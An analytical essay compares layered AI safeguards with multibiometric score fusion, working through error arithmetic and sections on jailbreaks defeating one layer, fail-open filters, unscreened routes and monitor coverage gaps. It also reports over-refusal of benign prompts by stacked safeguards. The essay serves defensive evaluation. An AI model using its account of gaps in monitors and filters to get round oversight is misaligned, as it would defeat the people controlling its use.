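# Whether layered AI safeguards fail when an attacker defeats only the weakest layer

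## Layered safeguards and multibiometric systems

AI developers usually use several safeguards to keep people from misusing a model: a filter on incoming requests, training that makes the model refuse harmful ones, a classifier that checks the answer, and monitoring after the answer is sent. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Each safeguard is a layer, and developers expect one layer to catch what another misses.

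A biometric system recognises people by a physical trait such as a face or a fingerprint, and a multibiometric system combines two or more traits. Many researchers considered the combination safer because an impostor would have to forge every trait, until studies showed that forging one could be enough. This raises the question of whether layered AI safeguards can also fail when an attacker defeats only the weakest layer.

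### An AI safeguard stack

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a full example of such a stack. It is a safety document for the Sol, Terra and Luna family of models.

The first layer is an input filter, usually a small classifier that scores the user's text for signs of harm. If the score is above a threshold set by the developer, the filter blocks the text or passes it on for closer checking. Filters can also flag harmless text. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) cites earlier work on detectors for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model will process. These detectors flagged harmless prompts for containing words like "ignore" or "system".

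The model can still refuse a request that gets past the filter. Developers train it on examples of dangerous requests and acceptable replies until it declines most requests of that kind. OpenAI tested these trained refusals with the other safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of prompts in the most severe biology category and refused about 1% of benign biology prompts.

The output classifier then checks the answer. In Sol and Terra, part of this check happens while the model is still writing. Classifiers track the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text. If these suggest harmful content, the system pauses the answer, and a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI also scans every conversation in two tiers. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower model,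 which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, checks whether the content breaks OpenAI's policy. This scan covers prompts as well as answers, so a real stack doesn't divide neatly into four successive gates.

OpenAI measured the scanning system on deliberately difficult cases. In biology, checking prompts caught 87.7% of the harmful cases, checking answers caught 89.7%, and the whole system caught 94.8%. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%. Compared with checking answers alone, using both checks added about five percentage points in biology and less than one in cybersecurity, which may mean that the two checks often miss the same cases.

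OpenAI's automated monitors look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. Staff review some of the flagged accounts, and the company can restrict or ban users. For a later model, OpenAI added a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this monitor runs alongside the model's work and can pause or end a conversation, but harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. The monitor does not run at all on one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, and for some requests through another it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

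### A multibiometric system

Multibiometric systems have fewer parts than layered AI safeguards. *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard design for a system that combines face and fingerprint. When a client enrols, the system stores a template of each trait with the client's identity. Someone who later claims that identity presents a face to a camera and a finger to a fingerprint sensor. A separate matcher for each trait compares the new sample with the stored template and gives a higher score for a closer match.

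With K traits there are K scores, written s = (s₁, …, s_K). A fusion rule f turns them into one number; it might simply take their average. The system accepts the claim if

f(s) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold that the designer has chosen, and rejects it otherwise. Combining the numbers before making any decision is called score fusion. The scores run in the opposite direction from those of an AI filter: a high matching score gets a person in, while a high harm score gets a request blocked.

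### Errors and attacks

Both kinds of system make two kinds of error, and both face two kinds of adversary.

| | Biometric system | AI safeguard stack |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the wrong one in | False acceptance: the system accepts an impostor. Its frequency is the false acceptance rate (FAR). | Miss: a layer lets a harmful request through. Its frequency is the miss rate. |
| Keeping the right one out | False rejection: the system rejects the genuine person. Its frequency is the false rejection rate (FRR). | False refusal: the system blocks a legitimate request. Its frequency is the false refusal rate. |
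| Adversary who makes no special effort | Zero-effort impostor: claims another person's identity but presents their own unaltered traits. | Someone who makes a harmful request in plain words. |
| Adversary who tries to deceive the check | Presentation attack, or spoof: shows the sensor a forged trait. | Jailbreak: a request that someone has reworked to get past a safeguard. |

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A biometric designer who raises t turns away more impostors but also more genuine clients. Retraining a model can have a similar effect. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, needless refusals of benign prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2% in OpenAI's tests, but the trade was worthwhile because the share of severe biology prompts that drew an unsafe response fell from 5.7% to 0.2%.

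Biometric researchers compute the ordinary FAR from zero-effort impostors only, and a separate spoof false acceptance rate (SFAR) from impostors who forge at least one trait. A very low FAR is so little evidence that the system will reject a fake finger. Biggio and colleagues point out that a single system has many SFARs, because the rate depends on which trait the impostor forges and on the kind of forgery. Forgeries don't affect the FRR, since genuine clients don't present any.

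AI test results need the same care. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published before the model's release, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests and that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Sol's 94.3% on severe biology prompts would, on its own, have given a rosier picture of its refusals. Sol's two scores come from different domains, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of jailbreaking alone. Older models can also be expected to score low on tests like these, because OpenAI explains in the Astra system card that the prompts in a similar set were built to break its earlier models.

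The mapping from biometrics to AI safeguards is limited because whether a request is harmful depends on a policy, and sometimes on who is asking, while whether a finger belongs to the claimed person is a matter of fact. A question about modifying a toxin may be routine from a vetted laboratory and alarming from an anonymous account. Miss rates and false refusal rates for AI therefore depend on the developer's policy, which the developer can change.

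### The argument for layers and the reply to it

The argument for layering is nearly the same in biometrics and AI safety. An impostor facing a face-and-fingerprint system must forge both a face and a fingerprint. A person who wants dangerous help from a model must get a request past the input filter, persuade the model not to refuse, and get the answer past the output classifier, all without alerting a monitor. For biological weapons, OpenAI is "less concerned" about one response getting past one layer because it supposes that an attacker would need tailored help many times, and frequent refusals or a ban would interrupt the work.

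Safety specialists often illustrate this argument with slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a hazard gets through only where the holes in all the slices line up. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing protect people from infection in this way, though none of them works perfectly alone. The layers work well together as long as their holes fall in different places, which is not guaranteed when developers build several layers from similar data. The analogy also comes from preventing accidents and disease, and an attacker, unlike a virus, may study the layers to find a way through.

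Forging one trait can defeat a multibiometric system whose fusion rule takes no account of forgery. Biggio and colleagues say this should have surprised nobody in security, citing the old rule that a system is only as secure as its weakest link.

Layered safeguards can fail like a chain, which breaks when any link does, or like a stack of cheese slices, which fails only when something gets through all of them. Which picture applies depends on how the system uses the layers' outputs, not on how many layers it has. If each layer can block a request by itself, an attacker who has beaten one still faces the others. If the system adds the layers' scores together, a high enough score from a forged fingerprint may make up for a poor face match.

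### How common layering is

Defence in depth is now ordinary practice among leading AI developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (second key update, November 2025), developers are adopting it to limit the damage when one safeguard fails, combining measures from training, deployment and later monitoring. Akinrele and Gowda find that industry practice has "largely converged" on model training plus input filters, output moderation and monitoring.

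The developers' documents from 2026 support this. OpenAI says it addresses cyber misuse through trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic can therefore tighten or relax a layer without changing the model.

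Such documents are good evidence that the layers exist but weaker evidence of how well they work, since the companies choose what to publish. OpenAI, for example, keeps part of its safeguards report private because the details could help attackers.

Developers limit how many layers they add and how strict they make each one because safeguards can also block legitimate users. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign requests, a safety margin it has chosen while it works on their accuracy. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

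Even a small false refusal rate matters, because most requests are legitimate. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests will stop about 10,000 of them to catch at most 100 harmful ones. Akinrele and Gowda argue for this reason that researchers should judge a detector at the low false refusal rates a real service can tolerate. A detector can have a high average score across all thresholds and still perform too poorly at those rates to be usable.

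### Three meanings of "weakest"

Whether a stack fails at its weakest layer depends on what "weakest" means, and there are at least three candidates.

The weakest layer can mean the least accurate one, with the highest miss rate on a fixed set of cases. This kind of weakness is the easiest to measure. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of GPT-5.6, the scan of prompts was weaker by this standard than the scan of answers, missing about 25% of harmful cases compared with about 20%.

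The weakest layer can also mean the one that is easiest to defeat, counting the attacker's time, money, skill and access. Accuracy is a poor guide to this, because a face matcher could be better than a fingerprint matcher at telling ordinary strangers apart and still be easier to fool. The face forgeries that Biggio and colleagues examined ranged from a photograph on a laptop screen to a wearable mask. Some of the photographs required no cooperation from the person they showed, whereas the fake fingerprints did require it. For AI safeguards, this kind of weakness is harder to find in published figures. OpenAI gives separate catch rates for its checks on prompts and on answers, but the effort it reports for automated jailbreak searches, more than 700,000 GPU hours, is a total for attacks on the model and its safeguards together.

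Defeating the weakest layer can do the most damage when other layers depend on it. In GPT-5.6's two-tier scan, the more careful safety reasoner examines only messages that fast classifiers have flagged. If the classifiers fail to recognise that a message concerns biology, it never reaches the reasoner. Account reviews draw on the same monitoring, so they may miss the evidence too.

The least accurate layer, the easiest layer to defeat, and the layer whose loss would do the most damage can all be different. In one hypothetical stack, the input filter is the least accurate layer because it misses the largest number of harmful requests. The model's refusals are the easiest to defeat because anyone can copy a working jailbreak from a web forum. Losing the topic classifier would do the most damage because it determines which requests reach the best reviewer. A developer who looked only at accuracy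 would work on the filter, which might barely hinder an attacker who had the jailbreak or a way around the topic classifier.

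## Pass every check or pass any check: the arithmetic of combined decisions

A system with two checks needs a rule for cases where they disagree. A person or request must pass both checks under an AND rule, also called a veto rule, but only one under an OR rule. A deposit box that needs two keys uses an AND rule. A phone that opens with a fingerprint or a passcode uses an OR rule, so its owner can still unlock it with wet hands.

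Whether a system requires passing every check or just one, each check gives a yes or no before the system combines the answers, so a very good score on one check cannot make up for a poor score on another the way it can in score fusion.

### Error rates under the two rules

Suppose two biometric tests have false acceptance rates a₁ and a₂ and false rejection rates r₁ and r₂. Suppose also that the tests are independent, so that passing one does not change an impostor's chance of passing the other, and the same is true for genuine clients.

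Under the AND rule, an impostor must pass both tests, which happens with probability a₁a₂. A genuine client must also pass both, so the system wrongly rejects genuine clients with probability 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). Under the OR rule, an impostor needs to pass only one test, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), and the system wrongly rejects a genuine client only if both tests do, with probability r₁r₂.

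| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | a₁a₂ | a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂ |
| False rejection rate | r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂ | r₁r₂ |

Each rule therefore reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The formulas extend to any number of layers, and for AI safeguards a becomes the miss rate and r the false refusal rate. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of checks on the actions of AI agents, separates the two errors in the same way: the stack misses a harmful action only if every layer misses it, but any single layer can raise a false alarm. Ten independent layers that each refuse 1% of legitimate requests will together refuse 9.6% of them.

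### Why a second test can make things worse

The computer scientist John Daugman used these formulas in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* to test the common belief that more information must be better. He took a weak test with both error rates at 1 in 100 and a strong test with both at 1 in 1,000, each set at its cross-over point, the threshold where the two error rates are equal. He then imagined 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users.

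| | False accepts | False rejects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak test alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Strong test alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both, AND rule | 1 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| Both, OR rule | 1,099 | 1 | 1,100 |

Combining the strong test with the weaker one makes 5.5 times as many errors as using the strong test alone, whether a person must pass both tests or only one. Daugman concluded that a strong biometric is better on its own than combined with a weaker one, as long as both stay at their cross-over points.

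That conclusion comes from adding the two kinds of error together, which treats them as equally bad. Compared with the strong test alone, the AND rule keeps out 99 more impostors and turns away 999 more genuine users. A laboratory that stores dangerous pathogens might accept that exchange. It could instead make the strong test stricter, but that may turn away even more genuine users. If the scores of impostors and genuine users follow bell curves of equal width, a strong test strict enough to allow only one false accept in 100,000 would reject about 2,770 genuine users, compared with 1,099 for the combination. The weak test is therefore worth having for someone who needs very few false accepts.

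Daugman also gave a condition for the combination to make fewer errors, by his count, than the stronger test alone. Under the AND rule, the designer must relax the weaker test until its false rejection rate is less than twice the stronger test's cross-over rate. Under the OR rule, the weaker test's false acceptance rate must be below the same limit.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A weaker test that rejects 1.5 genuine users in 1,000 satisfies it, yet if the stronger test stays where it was, the AND combination rejects about 250 of the 100,000 genuine users, which is already more than 200 errors. To find the stricter condition for this case, write e for the stronger test's cross-over rate. The combination makes fewer errors than the stronger test alone when

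a₁e + r₁ + e − r₁e < 2e,

which rearranges to

r₁ < e(1 − a₁) / (1 − e).

When error rates are small, the right-hand side is close to e, so the weaker test's false rejection rate has to fall to roughly the cross-over rate, here about 1 in 1,000.

A weaker test can meet this standard by becoming very lenient. On the same bell-curve assumption, relaxing Daugman's weak test until it rejected only 1 genuine user in 10,000 would let in 17.5% of impostors. Under the AND rule, the pair would then make about 18 false accepts and 110 false rejects, or 128 errors against the strong test's 200. Daugman relied on the same effect in his iris recognition system. When it required a match from both eyes, he could let up to 38% of the bits in an iris code disagree and still keep false accepts extremely rare.

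### Removing one layer

These figures describe zero-effort impostors. If an attacker can pass the first test every time, then a₁ = 1 and the AND rule's false acceptance rate becomes a₂, the rate of the second test. The OR rule's rate becomes 1 + a₂ − a₂ = 1.

In Daugman's example, the AND rule would admit 100 of 100,000 such attackers if they had defeated the weak test and 1,000 if they had defeated the strong one. The OR rule would admit all 100,000, whichever test they had defeated. The AND rule would still reject 1,099 genuine users in both cases, because the defeated test would continue to reject some of them.

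The lenient pair does much worse here. If an attacker defeats the strong test, the pair's false accepts rise from 18 to about 17,500, because the remaining test admits 17.5% of impostors. Tuning two layers together for ordinary traffic can therefore produce the lowest error count but leave very poor protection if the stronger layer fails.

Under the AND rule, a stack's joint miss rate can't exceed that of its best layer on the same cases, because any case that every layer misses is one that the best layer misses. This holds even if the layers aren't independent. Yang uses this limit in measuring stacks and gives an example in which two language models judged 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Each model missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both. That is about half of what either missed alone, but far more than the 1.1% expected if the judges were independent.

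The same reasoning implies that a stack under the veto rule refuses at least as many legitimate requests as its most restrictive layer would alone.

When all checks use the same score threshold, an AND rule passes an input only if its lowest score meets that threshold. Biometric researchers call this the minimum rule and have measured how well it resists forged traits.

The limit on joint misses assumes that the existing layer keeps its threshold when another layer is added. But developers often have to change that threshold, because the new layer adds its own false refusals.

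### Sharing a false refusal budget

Suppose a developer decides that the safeguards together may refuse 2% of legitimate requests. Suppose also that a detector's harm scores for legitimate and harmful requests each follow a bell curve, with the two centres three standard deviations apart.

With one detector, the developer sets the threshold 2.05 standard deviations above the average score of legitimate requests, so that 2% of them score higher. This threshold is 0.95 standard deviations below the average score of harmful requests, so the detector misses the 17.2% of harmful requests that score below it.

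With two independent detectors of the same quality under the AND rule, each can refuse only f of the legitimate requests, where

1 − (1 − f)² = 0.02,

so f is just over 1%. Both thresholds have to rise to 2.32, and each detector now misses 25.0% of harmful requests instead of 17.2%. Together they miss 25.0% of 25.0%, or 6.2%. A third layer would continue the pattern.

| Layers | False refusal rate of each | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate | Harmful requests that pass if one layer is defeated |
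|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 17.2% | 17.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 25.0% | 6.2% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 29.9% | 2.7% | 8.9% |

In every row, the safeguards block 2% of legitimate requests. Two layers are clearly better than one against ordinary misuse, and they still stop three quarters of harmful requests after an attacker defeats one of them. But the remaining layer then lets through 25.0% of harmful requests, compared with 17.2% if it had been the only layer from the start. The developer could get back to 17.2% by removing the defeated layer and letting the other block the full 2%, but would first have to notice the defeat.

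Whether the second layer is worth adding then depends on how likely attackers are to defeat a single layer completely. If that probability is q, the average share of harmful requests that pass the single layer is q + 0.172(1 − q). Once q is above about 9%, this exceeds 25.0%, the share that passes the pair when one of its layers is defeated. So a pair that is certain to lose one layer still blocks more harmful requests on average than a single layer with a one-in-ten chance of being defeated, provided that the pair's other layer holds.

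The proviso is the weak point. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable adversary may get past any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort, so a defender with limited resources might do better to build one very secure layer. The commenter zeshen objected that safety engineers don't treat this as a trade-off. They add a second barrier because even an excellent first one can fail, and they don't have to weaken either barrier to do so. OscarD replied that money and effort are limited. The false refusal budget supports OscarD here, since it would force the developer to loosen each layer even with unlimited money. But one layer would be better only against an attacker who could defeat both detectors in the pair and could not defeat the single detector, and in this example all the detectors are of equal quality.

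Independence also matters more when layers share a budget for false refusals. If the two detectors missed the same harmful requests but refused different legitimate ones, 25.0% of harmful requests would get through even without an attack, and a single detector using the whole budget would do better. To match that single detector, the second detector has to catch about 31% of the harmful requests the first one misses.

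False refusals can depart from the formula too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports tests of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, old open model, under a veto rule. The assembled stack refused 83 of 100 benign prompts, while the most restrictive safeguard alone led to 39 refusals. When the safeguards were tested separately, at least one refused 60 of the prompts, fewer than the 81 the formula predicts for independent refusals. The separate tests therefore underestimated how often the full stack would refuse benign prompts.

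The full stack refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused alone. The formula assumes that layers only make decisions, but two of the seven safeguards change the input to the rest of the system. One adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and the other replaces the prompt with several altered copies and takes a majority vote on the results. On 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, the full stack refused 398. Few developers would release such a product, but the experiment is a good reason to measure the whole stack's false refusal rate instead of calculating it from the parts.

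### Passing a layer and going round it

The rates so far cover only requests that a layer has checked. A harmful request can pass a layer that checks it and wrongly lets it through, or it can go round the layer and never be checked. Only the first case counts towards the layer's miss rate, so a filter that scores very well in tests can still protect a deployment poorly.

An AI service usually offers several routes to a model, such as a website, a phone app and a programming interface. The layers on each route may follow the AND rule, but the routes follow an OR rule, because a harmful request needs to get through only one of them. Suppose the two-layer stack above, with its 6.2% joint miss rate, screens 90% of harmful requests, and the other 10% arrive by a route with neither layer. The overall miss rate is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.062, or 15.6%. The rate is 100% for attackers who know about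 the open route and can use it.

One of several such arrangements described in public documentation is a check that fails open, meaning that requests continue when the check stops working. Google Cloud's Model Armor service screens prompts and answers for the company's Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening and continues processing the request if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. The company acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. However, if a request specifies a screening template that doesn't exist in the region, the request fails.

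Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the same choice for its Azure OpenAI service. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the response includes an error message indicating this. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message, and an application that withheld unfiltered answers would restore the veto.

Failing open is a reasonable choice against random faults. If both layers of the example stack were down together for 0.1% of the time, the miss rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Failing closed would refuse another 0.1% of legitimate requests, a twentieth of the budget. The comparison changes if harmful requests are more common during outages, because the average then understates how many get through. Even during an outage, the model itself can still refuse.

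Some routes lack a check by design. Google Cloud's integration doesn't screen documents or uploaded files, so developers have to call Model Armor separately to screen them. Microsoft doesn't apply its content filter to audio models such as Whisper, a speech-transcription model. It also lets approved customers turn the filters off or set them to label harmful content without blocking it. A layer that only labels content can't reject it, however accurate the labels are. Google Cloud's project-wide screening also inspects without blocking by default.

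In Yang's study, one of the judges often answered "review", which passes the decision to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% when those answers were counted as catches and 9.8% when they were counted as misses. The lower figure is right only if a reviewer is there to stop the action.

The way two filters combine can depend on a setting. If a Google Cloud customer uses project-wide Model Armor screening along with Gemini's built-in safety filters, both run and the stricter result applies, which is a veto rule. If the customer attaches a Model Armor template to an individual request, the template overrides the project-wide policy and the platform ignores the built-in filters. A customer who adds a template may therefore believe that two layers apply when only the template does.

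A route with fewer content checks can be limited to selected users. With its Mythos models, Anthropic relies on this selection for some of the protection that content checks provide on the public route. An outsider would have to obtain access before benefiting from the looser safeguards, so the route's security depends on the vetting and on how well the chosen users protect their accounts.

In January 2026, xAI restricted one route to image generation by its chatbot Grok but left others open. After people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, the company limited its image generation on the social network X to paying subscribers. According to Reuters' *Musk's AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026), the standalone Grok app still generated images for people without a subscription. TechSpot reported that free users could also still edit images elsewhere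 on X, because the restriction covered only public replies to the chatbot. X later announced a broader block on images of real people in revealing clothing, in places where such images are illegal.

A Reuters reporter had tested the first restriction by asking Grok on X to edit a photograph of him so that he was wearing a bikini. Grok declined, saying the tool was for paying subscribers. The new layer blocked that request, but users could get the same kind of picture from the app without defeating it.

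## Combining scores: why one forged trait can be enough

Score fusion usually distinguishes genuine clients from ordinary impostors better than the AND and OR rules do, because it accounts for how close each match was. But an excellent score on one trait can make up for a poor score on another, which helps an impostor who can forge only one trait.

### Four fusion rules

The face matcher produces a score s₁, and the fingerprint matcher produces a score s₂. The sum rule adds them, which leads to the same decisions as averaging them. A weighted sum first multiplies each score by a number that reflects how much the designer trusts that matcher. The product rule multiplies the two scores together, and the minimum rule uses only the lower one.

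Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. One person scores 0.5 on both the face and the fingerprint, and another scores 0.1 on the face and 0.9 on the fingerprint.

| Rule | Fused score for 0.5 and 0.5 | Fused score for 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The sum rule gives these two people the same combined score. The product and minimum rules both rank the uneven pair of scores lower, which seems sensible if the 0.9 might come from a forged finger.

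The likelihood ratio rule works from past data:

f(s₁, s₂) = p(s₁, s₂ | genuine) / p(s₁, s₂ | impostor).

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which genuine clients produce a given pair of scores, divided by the rate at which impostors do. A ratio of 50 means that the pair is fifty times as common among genuine clients as among impostors. Designers usually treat the traits as independent, so they can calculate a ratio for each trait and multiply the two.

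If the designer knows both distributions exactly, no other rule has a lower false acceptance rate at the same false rejection rate. But this guarantee covers only the kind of impostor in the data, so if the data contain only zero-effort impostors, the rule may be a poor choice against forgers.

### How a high score offsets a low one

The earlier example of two equally good, independent detectors also applies to a face matcher and a fingerprint matcher. On each matcher, impostors' own traits score 0 on average and genuine clients' traits score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The system is again allowed to reject 2% of genuine clients.

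Under the sum rule, the total for genuine clients averages 6, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. To reject 2% of these clients, the designer sets the threshold at 3.10, which is 2.05 standard deviations below their average. The total for zero-effort impostors averages 0, and only 1.4% of them reach 3.10. The AND rule let through 6.2% in the earlier example, so the sum rule is clearly better against zero-effort impostors.

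Now suppose an impostor forges the fingerprint perfectly, meaning that forged fingers score exactly as genuine ones do. The impostor still has to present their own face, and the system accepts them if

s₁ ≥ 3.10 − s₂.

Under the sum rule, if the forged finger scores 3, the average for a genuine finger, the face needs to score only 0.10. Impostors' own faces average 0, so nearly half of them score that high. When variation in the forged finger's score is included, the sum rule accepts 47% of these impostors. The AND rule requires a face score of at least 0.68 however good the forged finger is, and it accepts 24.7%. To get down to that rate, the sum rule would need a higher threshold, which would reject about 7.5% of genuine clients.

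The likelihood ratio rule is the best possible rule against zero-effort impostors, but it also accepts 47% of people with one perfect forgery. With these bell curves, the logarithm of the ratio is 3s − 4.5 for each trait, or 3(s₁ + s₂) − 9 for the pair. This increases with the sum of the scores, so the rule makes the same decisions as adding the scores.

In *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (2016), Wild, Radu and colleagues describe sum-rule fusion as highly sensitive to a single forged sample because one outlying score shifts the whole total. A median would shift less, but the median of two scores is their average, so it helps only in systems with at least three scores.

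Few forgeries are perfect, so in the next table the forged trait's average score rises in steps from the impostor average of 0 to the genuine average of 3. The table also shows a system that uses only the forged trait, with the same 2% false rejection rate.

| Average score of the forged trait | That trait alone | Both traits, sum rule | Both traits, AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than the impostor's own) | 17.2% | 1.4% | 6.2% |
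| 1 | 52.1% | 6.9% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 85.4% | 21.9% | 22.7% |
| 3 (perfect forgery) | 98.0% | 47.3% | 24.7% |

The sum rule accepts fewer impostors until the forgery's scores are about two thirds of the way to genuine scores. Beyond that point the AND rule is safer, because it accepts at most the 25% of impostors whose own faces pass. A designer choosing between the two rules therefore needs some idea of how good the forgeries will be.

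The table also supports part of the old belief in multibiometric security. An impostor with a perfect fake finger would get past a fingerprint matcher 98% of the time, and adding a face check roughly halves that under the sum rule. But adding a fingerprint check to a face system makes it less secure against attackers who can forge fingers but not faces. The face matcher alone would accept 17.2% of them, and adding the fingerprint check raises this to 47.3% under the sum rule. Even under the AND rule, the rate rises to 24.7%, because the two checks share one limit on false rejections.

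A simulation study, *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011), reached a similar conclusion with the sum, product and Bayes rules. Fused systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single matchers.

### The first studies assumed perfect forgeries

In 2009, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju examined how secure a multibiometric system is once an impostor has forged one trait (*Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*). Wild and colleagues credit this line of work as the first to address the problem.

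Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009) report results for a system that combined face and fingerprint in a companion paper in Portuguese, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*. They created virtual clients by randomly pairing faces and fingerprints from two separate public collections, then used 40 clients to train the fusion rules and 60 to test them. They repeated this ten times. To simulate a forged face, they combined an impostor's own fingerprint with a genuine sample of the client's face.

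With its threshold set to accept 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the likelihood ratio rule accepted 42.99% of impostors with a perfectly forged face. The weighted sum rule's false acceptance rate also rose sharply. The forged face affected the likelihood ratio rule most, even though that rule had been among the best in tests without forgery.

Ling and colleagues explain that designers normally estimate the impostor distribution from people who haven't forged anything. The rule therefore treats a high face score as strong evidence that the person is genuine, which a forger can exploit. Two alternative rules that allowed for forgery accepted fewer than 5% of the same impostors but were somewhat less accurate.

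Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, found that forging either trait dramatically increased false acceptance. They also pointed out that every added trait gives an intruder another place to attack. People who argue for multibiometric systems usually count the extra work of forging every trait but overlook the extra choice of which trait to forge.

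When a system combines two traits, forging one supplies half of the evidence. In *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters*, Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010) used face, iris and fingerprint scores and outlined a way to test systems against an impostor who forges only some of the traits. Akhtar (2012) reviewed these early studies in a doctoral thesis, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, and concluded that one forged trait can be enough to defeat a system even when it combines more than two.

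A third trait can still help a lot. If the worked example had three equally accurate traits, the sum rule would accept 7.9% of impostors who forged one trait perfectly, compared with 47.3% with two traits. The AND rule would accept 8.9%, so it would lose its advantage over the sum rule. If impostors forged two of the three traits, the sum rule would accept 63% and the AND rule 30%.

The early studies mostly simulated forgeries by drawing scores from the distribution of genuine users' scores. Their results therefore show how fusion rules respond to a perfect forgery, but provide little evidence about whether anyone could make one.

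### Partial forgeries

In 2011, Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, asked whether a much poorer forgery would also work. They introduced a number called fake strength, α, which is 0 when forged scores look like those of an ordinary impostor and 1 when they look like genuine ones. In between, both the average and the spread of the forged scores move in proportion:

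μ_F = αμ_G + (1 − α)μ_I and σ_F = ασ_G + (1 − α)σ_I.

Here μ is an average, σ is a standard deviation, and F, G and I stand for forged, genuine and impostor.

They used a set of scores published by NIST, the US standards agency, from 517 people. The scores came from two face matchers and from one fingerprint matcher applied to the left and right index fingers. Pairing each face matcher with each finger gave them four systems, all using the likelihood ratio rule. They fitted bell curves to the scores and calculated how false acceptance would change as α increased.

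In one system, the threshold accepted 1% of ordinary impostors, but it accepted more than half of those with a forged fingerprint once the forged scores had moved about 15% of the way towards genuine ones. Forging the fingerprint raised the acceptance rate very steeply in all four systems. Forging the face raised it more gradually, but a strong enough forgery still pushed it above 10% in every system.

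Such a poor copy can do so much damage because, when a matcher separates people very well, 15% of the distance between impostors and genuine clients can be a long way. If the two averages were 20 standard deviations apart and all the scores had the same spread, the average forgery would score three standard deviations above the average impostor. A threshold that accepts 1% of ordinary impostors would be only 2.33 standard deviations above that average, so about three quarters of the forgeries would pass, even though their scores would still be much closer to an impostor's than to a genuine client's. The likelihood ratio rule would rely mainly on a matcher this accurate, so a much weaker face check would do little to stop the forgeries.

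A strength of 0.15 doesn't measure the effort a forgery takes, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that strengths for faces and fingerprints aren't comparable. The study also used no real forgeries. Its bell curves and proportional shift were working assumptions, because researchers then had almost no suitable data on how forged traits score.

### Real forgeries and the dispute over perfect ones

The same research group at the University of Cagliari then tested real forgeries. In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) confirmed that forging a single trait can defeat a system that combines face and fingerprint. They also found that assuming a perfect forgery can be too pessimistic.

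Akhtar's thesis gives figures for both points. Akhtar set each system's threshold to accept 1% of ordinary impostors, then compared real forgeries with simulated perfect ones. The results below use the likelihood ratio rule and two pairs of forgery collections, one pair more effective than the other.

| Forged trait | Real forgeries accepted | Simulated perfect forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint, more effective collection | 64.9% | 95.2% |
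| Fingerprint, less effective collection | 21.3% | 96.8% |
| Face, more effective collection | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Face, less effective collection | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Real fingerprint forgeries succeeded much less often than perfect ones would have, but even the weaker collection raised false acceptance from about 1% to 21%. Even a perfect face forgery hardly helped the attacker. The face matcher was much less accurate than the fingerprint matcher, so the rule gave its scores little weight. This probably also explains the contrast with Ling and colleagues, whose simulated face forgeries succeeded 43% of the time against the same type of rule with different matchers.

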